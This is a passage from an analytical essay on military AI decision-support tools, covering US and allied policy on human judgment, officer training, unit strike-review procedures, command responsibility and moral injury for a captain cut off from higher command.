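On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That wording would help a cut-off captain if it led to tools that show the limits of her engagement authority and do not propose strikes beyond them.

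The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so it is not yet known what the revision will change, or whether it will restore the rule on lost links or cover decision support. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators might learn of a new version before the public does. Congress has also required annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver. These laws help Congress monitor the policy, but none specifies how much judgment a person must exercise.

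The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current practice.

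The shift would matter to a junior leader because monitoring a machine requires a link to it for as long as it acts, while starting an attack requires only enough contact to give the order. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it working in an initial form by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If the directive is still unsettled by then, the new command could be buying and fielding systems under definitions that are about to change.

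### How allied wordings compare

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise such a weapon in real time or control it through limits set beforehand. If those limits were sound, a British captain could satisfy the policy even after losing contact with the weapon. Under the policy's wider principles, which cover military AI generally, including decision support, people should understand the systems they work with well enough for their role. For the captain, that should include knowing which functions have stopped working offline.

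In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Members agreed to use AI with appropriate levels of judgment and care, under clear human responsibility. The principles are not limited to weapons, so they also apply to a recommendation on a laptop. They would require somebody to answer for the captain's use of the tool, but they do not set a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation or a maximum age for the data behind it.

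An officer is bound by the same law of war under all these wordings. The Cove makes this point for Australian readers, whose forces may fight beside partners with different policies. Its article offers draft unit procedures because Australia's formal doctrine does not yet provide them. The differences in wording would mainly affect the orders a captain receives. One partner might require her to watch a drone until it strikes, while another might let her set an area and a time limit and then switch off her radio.

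### Whether the standard is too vague to use

Human Rights Watch objects that the American directive does not make clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. It prefers the word "control", which covers the physical ability to stop a system as well as the mental act of judging. The Pentagon removed several references to control in 2023, and an official explained that the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment. But "meaningful" control has much the same problem as "appropriate" judgment. Just Security calls both terms ambiguous, and the tracking and tracing conditions explain the idea but set no threshold for how much of either is enough.

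The American government defends the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of fighting and the function within the weapon. For example, requiring two people to study the original image before every strike would be sensible for a planned attack on a house, but the delay could kill a gun crew with only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

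That is a good argument against putting one fixed procedure into a directive for every weapon the Pentagon owns. It does not help a captain who has ninety seconds before the next mortar rounds land. She cannot work out in that time what level of judgment suits her weapon, her data and the farm in front of her. Somebody with more time has to do this beforehand and give her the result as an order, perhaps with a checklist. For instance:

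- ignore any strike recommendation based on a civilian count more than an hour old;
- look at the latest drone image before approving a strike on a building;
- if there is no time to look, use smoke or move, and fire only at a mortar position that you can see is clear of civilians.

These rules would sometimes be wrong. A one-hour limit would not suit every target, so a careful commander would set different limits for different kinds of target. But two captains with the same order and the same information would take the same steps, even if they then disagreed about whether to fire. A standard that achieves this can guide a decision made in ninety seconds, and the wording of the national policy can still be flexible.

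Responsibility for deciding how much human judgment is enough is less clear for decision support than for weapons. Under the directive, senior officials must verify that most new autonomous weapons allow appropriate judgment, and the heads of the armed services must build it into semi-autonomous ones. The directive gives no official a corresponding duty for a planning tool that falls outside the definition of a weapon. Unless another rule assigns the decision, it may fall by default to the battalion that issues the tool or the captain who uses it.

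## Training, unit procedures and responsibility for the outcome

If nobody above the captain has settled how much human judgment is enough, much depends on the judgment she brings with her. Some military writers therefore rely on the leader and her unit, more than on software or policy, to keep decisions ethical. They want to train officers to judge well and to give units fixed routines for handling machine advice.

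### Practical wisdom and moral deskilling

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, assesses conduct by the character and judgment of the person who acts, more than by rules or results. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff School, apply it to decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They build on Aristotle's concept of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to work out what is right in a particular situation. Aristotle distinguished it from technical skill, which follows fixed rules. Calculating how far a mortar shell's fragments will fly takes technical skill, while deciding whether to fire the shell at a farm with a family inside takes practical wisdom.

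Aristotle held that people acquire virtues by practising them, so they become brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson infer that an officer who keeps working through hard choices gets better at them, while one who keeps deferring to software forms a habit of deferring. They call the resulting loss of skill moral deskilling. It can happen even if the software's advice is good, because the officer reaches the right answer without doing the reasoning. But they also regard routinely ignoring a useful tool as a lack of prudence.

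This loss of skill would affect a cut-off leader most, because she may lose the software's advice just when she needs the skill. A colonel who learned to plan before such software existed may lose some of that ability, while a lieutenant who has always had the software may never develop it.

Moral deskilling could also weaken the trust that mission command depends on. If software drafts most of a lieutenant's plans, her battalion commander learns very little about her from them, so he has poor grounds for deciding how much authority she should have when the link fails.

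Ringquist and Thompson do not measure moral deskilling or address whether it affected the Israeli officers who used AI in Gaza. The experiments with cadets do not establish whether it occurs. Salatino's cadets felt less responsible while an AI advised them, but this does not show that their judgment was worse afterwards without it. A direct test would be to randomly assign lieutenants to train for several months with or without the software, then have both groups judge the same cases without it. Experienced officers and lawyers could identify the answers that no reasonable commander would give.

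Software used in combat may not do much of the damage to junior leaders' judgment, because most of them probably weigh civilian deaths against military advantage very rarely in real operations and get most of their practice in training. Software that answers the training exercises for them could take away much of that practice. But an instructor could also use software to generate twenty versions of the farm compound in an afternoon and make a lieutenant defend her decision in each. The effect on her judgment would depend largely on how schools and units used the technology.

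### Training with and without the software

Ringquist and Thompson recommend that training with AI teach officers not to over-rely on it, that officers learn the basic planning methods both with and without it, and that they understand what the software can and cannot do. An instructor could combine these aims in one field exercise, in which a lieutenant starts with a working link, loses it halfway through, and continues with the functions that still work on her laptop. Some of the software's recommendations would be wrong in ways she could discover from her own drone video.

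The exercise has to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. If every memorable recommendation is wrong, the junior leader will learn to reject them all. The instructor should also grade how she checked the advice, not only whether the attack succeeded, since a careless approval may turn out well by luck.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, Filler proposes a standard for passing such training: a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. An instructor could test this by asking a captain which of the tool's functions depend on the battalion's data and what the tool does when that data stops arriving. The standard would also require the people who issue the tool to explain its limits, because a captain cannot explain limits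 she has not been told about.

In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, Major James Hurley (2026), an American fighter pilot, argues that preparation should start with the planners. He writes about uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out tasks as well as give advice. He would have planners keep authority over actions whose effects reach beyond the immediate fight, such as changing the planned time of a strike, and leave purely tactical actions to the pilot. He would also have them specify what the machine may do. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might supply sensor data to help identify a contact, but only a person could declare it hostile and give permission to fire.

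Under Hurley's division, a captain on the ground would choose her own route, but higher command would decide whether to destroy a bridge. Planners would also have to write conditional authorities for any decisions reserved for higher command that she should make when the link fails.

Hurley also objects to training mainly in simulators. According to a 2024 report to Congress that he cites, Air Force officials expected to train virtually with the new aircraft, partly because flying them less could save on maintenance. Hurley considers simulators necessary but insufficient, since real flights bring weather, faults and unexpected behaviour. Live training with decision support should cost far less, because a platoon can take a laptop on an exercise it already planned to hold. The exercise would also test the tool under conditions that a classroom lacks, such as jammed radios, flat batteries and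 tired lieutenants.

Poor preparation leaves the operator to make up for other people's mistakes. Hurley compares her to a baseball batter who starts with two strikes against her.

### Five procedures for a unit

The Cove's 2026 article offers Australian units five draft procedures to adapt and try out. It opens with a commander who receives an AI recommendation and has ninety seconds to approve a strike. A lawyer on the radio has thirty of those seconds to advise him. A captain who has lost her link to higher command may have to decide in the same ninety seconds without a lawyer's advice.

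The easiest procedure to keep is a spoken check. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and a label for the source of its data, and the commander repeats each item before approving the strike. Two people can do this without a radio, and a leader working alone can use a written checklist. Hearing the model's name would tell the commander that the laptop had switched to a weaker local one. The draft does not include the age of the data, and an isolated unit should add it. Hurley wants systems to report when, where and with what kind of sensor they collected their data, and a cut-off captain could ask her operator for the same details.

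The next procedure is to flag a recommendation if the training data behind it are suspect, for instance because a partner supplied them, their origin is unknown, or the model was recently updated. The flag changes what the unit must record and whether it holds a review, but it does not stop the strike, so it does more to help the unit learn than to protect the people at the target. Software can attach some flags offline, but a captain who sees one on every recommendation will soon stop noticing them. The battalion could make flags more useful by requiring an action for each one, such as looking at the original image before firing.

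The third procedure requires a second reviewer for strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm. If only an officer at battalion headquarters may fill that role, losing the link blocks all these strikes. The order should name a substitute in the captain's unit, perhaps her second-in-command or a platoon's senior sergeant. The substitute can veto a strike but cannot give the captain authority that her superior withheld. Subordinates may hesitate to contradict their commander, so the unit should practise vetoes in exercises. The order must also specify what a leader does if no reviewer is available. The cautious default is to forbid strikes above the threshold.

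In The Cove's fourth procedure, the lawyer asks five questions before a strike. The captain can ask them herself, but she may not be able to answer them all. The table shortens the questions and applies them to the farm compound.

| Question | The captain's answer with the link down | What could help beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Does evidence other than the AI show that the target is lawful? | Yes for the mortar, if her soldiers can see it firing | Practice in confirming targets by eye or from original video |
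| Is the expected civilian harm proportionate? | Uncertain, because her civilian count is five hours old | A rule on what to assume when a count is old |
| Where did the data come from, and do any flags apply? | She may know, if the laptop stores this information | A display that shows the source and age of the data offline |
| Do our own rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever standard a partner built into the tool? | No, unless she can expect no civilian harm | A card listing her limits and any conditional authority |
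| What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | Probably whether anyone is still in the house | A small drone ready to fly |

The Cove's script is meant to supplement a lawyer's judgment. It cannot replace a lawyer, who might notice a problem that none of its questions covers. Before the operation, the battalion's lawyer could go through likely cases with the captain, including a mortar firing from an occupied farm. The captain would then have some advice to remember, although the real farm would differ from the one they discussed.

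The last procedure is a review after the strike, so the unit doesn't need a link to higher headquarters at the time. The unit records which model it used, the model's confidence, the checks people made and any flag on the data, and higher headquarters looks for patterns across many strikes. A cut-off unit's laptop has to save this information, including the image the captain saw. She may have to destroy the laptop to keep the enemy from capturing it, so the unit needs a copy on another device or at least written notes.

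Reviewers who know that civilians died will find it hard to judge the decision as if they didn't know, so they should judge it from the saved record before learning the result. The draft covers only strikes that took place, so a captain who rejected a correct warning about an enemy gun, and lost soldiers as a result, might never trigger a review. Units that want to find both kinds of mistake should also review a sample of rejected recommendations.

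### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the captain's software marks the farm as empty, she fires, and four civilians die. If recent video gave her good reason to believe the family had left, and she took the other feasible precautions, she may have made a reasonable mistake and broken no law. If she approved the strike in two seconds and ignored washing on the line in the same video, she may have breached her duty to verify the target and minimise harm. The software's recommendation would not excuse her. It carries less authority than an order, and the ICRC teaches soldiers that they have a duty to refuse even an order if it is plainly unlawful.

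Her superior may also be responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds superiors to account for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The ICRC regards command responsibility as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

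These duties apply to junior leaders too. The ICRC counts even a non-commissioned leader with only a few subordinates as a commander. The captain is therefore responsible for how she handles breaches by her sergeants, just as her battalion commander is for handling breaches by the captain. If she knows that a sergeant approves all of the software's suggested targets without checking them, she has to step in before he attacks the wrong one.

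While the link is down, the battalion commander cannot see or stop a breach, so he has to take most of his feasible measures before and after the isolation. Beforehand, he can train the captain, set clear limits and find out how the tool performs offline. When contact returns, he has to investigate any sign of a breach and act on it. If earlier reviews had shown him that the captain fired without checking and he had done nothing, he would find it much harder to use the broken link as an excuse.

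Articles 86 and 87 are harder to apply to a bad tool, because they concern breaches by people and software is not a subordinate. Suppose the battalion commander knew that the program could not detect people inside houses and issued it without a warning. If the captain acted reasonably on what she knew, there would be no breach of hers for him to answer for, but he might still have failed in his own duty to take precautions when planning attacks. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* notes that a commander can violate the law of war even if the conduct does not meet the International Criminal Court's definition of a war crime.

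Professional responsibility can go further than criminal guilt. In Filler's example, a U.S. Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision can still lose her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. A battalion commander who sent out a poorly trained captain with an untested tool could lose his command for the same reason.

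Filler also assigns responsibility to developers, for design limits and biases that they could foresee, and to states, for the rules and institutions that govern the systems. But Articles 86 and 87 address states and military superiors, so they provide no direct way to hold a software company accountable. National laws on contracts, products or fraud might in some countries. Written disclosure of a program's limits would help to establish who was at fault. If the company told the army that its program could not see into houses, investigators would need to find out who issued it without passing on the warning. Much of the blame belongs with the company if it knew and did not tell the army.

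### Misplaced blame and moral injury

People may still blame the person who pressed the button. Devitt's (2022) chapter *Bad, mad, and cooked* distinguishes three explanations for soldiers wrongly harming civilians. "Bad apples" kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to control their decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose own institutions put them in conditions where they can hardly decide well.

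Devitt holds that a person deserves moral blame only if she understood the situation, was able to act and was free to decide. Someone with poor information is not to blame unless her ignorance was her own doing. A captain who skipped the training on her tool's limits would therefore have a much weaker excuse than one whose laptop switched models without her knowledge. A public inquiry might not distinguish between them, since both approved the strike.

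Devitt's military example is the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with measures such as removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. MSF asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer. In Devitt's view, individuals took the blame while nobody higher up answered for the system of people and technology around them. The example is not a perfect fit, because those punished included a general as well as the aircraft's crew, and Devitt does not attribute the attack to AI.

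Misplaced blame can contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Devitt writes that it can also arise when an operator becomes an "extreme moral witness". A captain who watches a family through her drone for an hour and then attacks the mortar beside them may find the decision very hard to live with, even if it was lawful. Devitt cites a 2019 Air Force study that found post-traumatic stress disorder in 6.15% of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft. The disorder is distinct from moral injury, and Devitt stresses that most of these pilots suffer neither.

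Among other remedies, Devitt suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees, or to spread it across a team. This could ease the work of analysts who review damage after strikes. It would be risky before a strike, because a captain who never sees a family in the footage may not realise that she should hold fire. A small isolated unit also has few people to share the viewing.

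Devitt wants soldiers to feel responsible for their decisions without feeling more guilt than their part deserves. Filler is more wary of trying to remove the distress of killing, because he thinks that distress restrains soldiers. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a captain can feel the weight of a decision she made herself without also taking the blame for a hidden fault in her laptop.

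To find such problems early, Devitt proposes interviewing operators about individual decisions, including when they felt responsible, capable, and free to apply their own judgment. A battalion could do this after an exercise in which the link failed, then change the tool or the orders before deployment. The answers would be useful but incomplete because they would only show how the decision felt, and what appears on a screen can influence people's choices even when they feel entirely free.

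Devitt also draws on a 2013 decision of the British Supreme Court about the deaths of British soldiers in Iraq. The court thought a breach of the duty of care was easier to find in decisions about training or equipment made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks, than in decisions made in contact with the enemy. The case concerned a government's duty to its own soldiers, not to foreign civilians, but its reasoning still supports examining who chose and tested the captain's software before judging what she did with it in ninety seconds.

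### Refusing a more precise tool

A captain might avoid some of these risks by leaving the software off. Filler argues that refusing to use it can also give a commander "dirty hands", a philosopher's term for the guilt that remains after a leader does harm for good reasons. If using a well-constrained AI tool would kill fewer civilians, a commander who prefers a familiar but less precise method accepts deaths she could have avoided, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a software fault.

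Some uses of AI make this argument quite persuasive. Devitt describes a study by the American research organisation CNA that examined more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and identified four ways AI might help: alerting forces to civilians passing through, spotting changes since the last collateral damage estimate, noticing that a force has confused one vehicle with another, and recognising protected symbols. A captain could use some of these functions on her own drone video without a network. They mostly give her more reasons to hesitate, so she would need a good reason to refuse them. The study does not show how many deaths such tools would prevent.

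The argument becomes harder when the tool is "less proven", as Filler allows it may be. Suppose that strikes planned without software kill two civilians on average. With the software, they kill one if it works offline as promised and five if it does not. Let *p* be the chance that it works. The expected number of deaths with the software is

1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*,

which is below two only if *p* is greater than 0.75. A captain who has no idea how the tool performs offline cannot claim that much confidence. Filler accepts the general point, since he says that a simpler and more predictable system may be ethically preferable to a more advanced one that its users cannot understand.

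Comparing two ways of attacking can also make the more precise one seem like a duty when it would be better not to attack. But if the mortar has pinned down the captain's soldiers, holding fire also carries some guilt.

Another objection is that a person killed on an algorithm's decision becomes a mere data point, which offends human dignity even if fewer people die. Filler takes this objection seriously but notes that people who judge actions by their results would often put saving lives first. The objection applies mainly to autonomous weapons and has much less force against software that warns a captain about a family in the house, provided she still makes the decision.

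Ringquist and Thompson's worry about moral deskilling is a different reason for the captain to refuse the tool. It could save lives in this attack but leave her less able to judge the next one, when her laptop may have failed. She can keep her skill by switching the software off in exercises, where a worse decision kills nobody, and still use it in combat for tasks where tests have shown it to be reliable. Those tests have to happen before the link fails, so a battalion commander who had time to arrange them and did not bears more responsibility than a captain who must guess whether the tool works.
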